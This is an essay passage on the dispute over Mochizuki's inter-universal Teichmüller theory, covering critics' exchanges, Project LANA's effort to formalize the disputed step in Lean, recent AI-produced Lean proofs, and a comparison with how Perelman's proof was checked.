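In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) objected that Scholze and Stix had raised vague doubts without rigorously proving their negative claims, and that they had merged objects which the theory has to keep apart. In his view, they had refuted their own summary rather than the theory, like the critics who attacked Bostrom's paperclip example without addressing the reasoning behind it.

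A capable critic has to state a claim in a form its author would accept, and Mochizuki denies that Scholze and Stix did this. Taken literally, this condition lets an author disqualify any critic by rejecting their restatement. Ivan Fesenko, one of Mochizuki's supporters, went further. Peter Woit, who has followed the dispute on his blog, reports in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Fesenko wanted mathematicians to ignore sceptics who had not studied IUT continuously for two years. That rule would leave the judgement almost entirely to people who believe the proof.

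In 2020, a journal of Mochizuki's institute accepted the papers. He was its editor in chief, but the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision, according to *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020). The papers came out in 2021, and the experts remained divided. In 2023, the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential defect in the theory. The dispute was still open two years later, so a lack of reward is unlikely to have sustained it.

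In *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025), Kirti Joshi faults both sides. He argues that Mochizuki's proof needs many versions of a certain structure, and that Mochizuki never properly established that there is more than one. He thinks Scholze and Stix recognised this problem but wrongly concluded that many versions cannot exist.

### Translating the argument for a computer

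Project LANA's members want to write the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They include Hoshi and specialists from outside Kyoto. At five intensive meetings between February 2025 and February 2026, they narrowed the dispute to one question about the step to Corollary 3.12. The question, which they call the "wall", is whether two constructions agree once one allows for the theory's looseness.

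One member, Adam Topaz, then wrote a skeleton of the logic in Lean, and Mochizuki's group proposed code to fill the gap. The result still contained many unexplained parts. *On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) presents Lean as a tool for communication as well as verification, and in this case Lean let the two sides state exactly what they disagreed about.

The project's interim report of July 2026 gives no verdict. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) explains that the members can't yet tell whether they have found a real gap or have failed to understand the theory deeply enough. In *Various and Sundry*, Woit (2026) sees a gap exactly where Scholze and Stix said there was one, though he calls this a non-expert opinion. A commenter there quoted the part of the LANA report that disagrees with Scholze and Stix. The project accepts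 that Scholze and Stix's matches between number lines are inconsistent, but thinks Mochizuki's intended argument doesn't use those matches and depends instead on a different compatibility, which is "not manifestly false" but which the project can't prove.

The project is stuck at this point because it has no written argument to translate, not because of the labour of writing Lean code. In September 2026, TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reported that an AI system had translated the proof of that theorem into 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, but mathematicians had accepted that proof long before.

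### Checking a proof that nobody understands

People can now confirm that a proof written in Lean is sound without understanding it, but the argument that unexplained work escapes criticism assumes that this is impossible. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in about 17 million lines of Lean. No human had read it through by the next day, when, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it.

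People still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen compared OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with the Lean code released alongside it. The team found that the two did not correspond. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, but it does not verify the paper.

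AI systems may also make it quicker to find errors in long human-written proofs. Alessandro Maria Masullo's 940-page manuscript on the Riemann hypothesis came out on the same day as Alpöge's proof. SBS's *[AFTER 8 SPECIAL] 30년 '리만 가설' 연구한 수학자도 "체념"…AI가 바꿔버린 증명의 세계* says someone reported a problem in it about eight hours later, after several AI models helped with the search. Masullo may still be able to fix the problem.

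### What differed besides clarity

Perelman's papers were hard to read too, so obscurity alone can't explain why mathematicians checked them in under four years and are still arguing about Mochizuki's after fourteen. The cases differ in several other ways:

| | Perelman | Mochizuki |
|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Used Richard Hamilton's Ricci flow, a method that specialists already knew | Mostly used his own |
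| Author's help | Lectured in the United States in 2003 but left the expositions to others | Stayed away from workshops, but met critics in Kyoto and replied in writing |
| Early partial results | Readers could check the first paper before finishing the second | The disputed step comes before the main result |
| Agreement on errors | The explainers identified gaps and filled them | The two sides disagree about whether there is a gap |

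Shared concepts probably mattered a great deal. Kleiner and Lott could write for "readers with a solid background in geometric analysis" because such readers existed, and Hamilton helped Morgan and Tian. Few people had a comparable background for IUT. Willingness to explain is harder to judge. Mochizuki seems to have spent more time answering his critics than Perelman did, though he often told them they had misunderstood.

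The most important difference may be that Perelman's proof was correct. Competent people can fill the gaps in a correct proof, but nobody can fill a gap if the missing step is false. If Corollary 3.12 does not follow, a clearer explanation could only have revealed the failure sooner. Perelman's work may therefore have been easier to check partly because it was correct.

These two proofs are among the most famous of the century, and people usually compare them because they turned out so differently. Most obscure papers don't attract three teams of expositors or a million-dollar prize. The two cases show that writing an exposition can be a way to check a proof, and that a missing explanation can delay a specific objection for years. They don't show how often either happens, or that a clearer version of IUT would have ended the dispute.

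Much alignment work has no agreed standard of proof. Jenner and colleagues could write out Wentworth's theorems in full, but there is no point at which everyone would agree that an argument about the goals of future AI systems is complete. Lean could confirm that a theorem about agents follows from a definition of "agent", though someone would still have to argue that the definition fits the systems people build.
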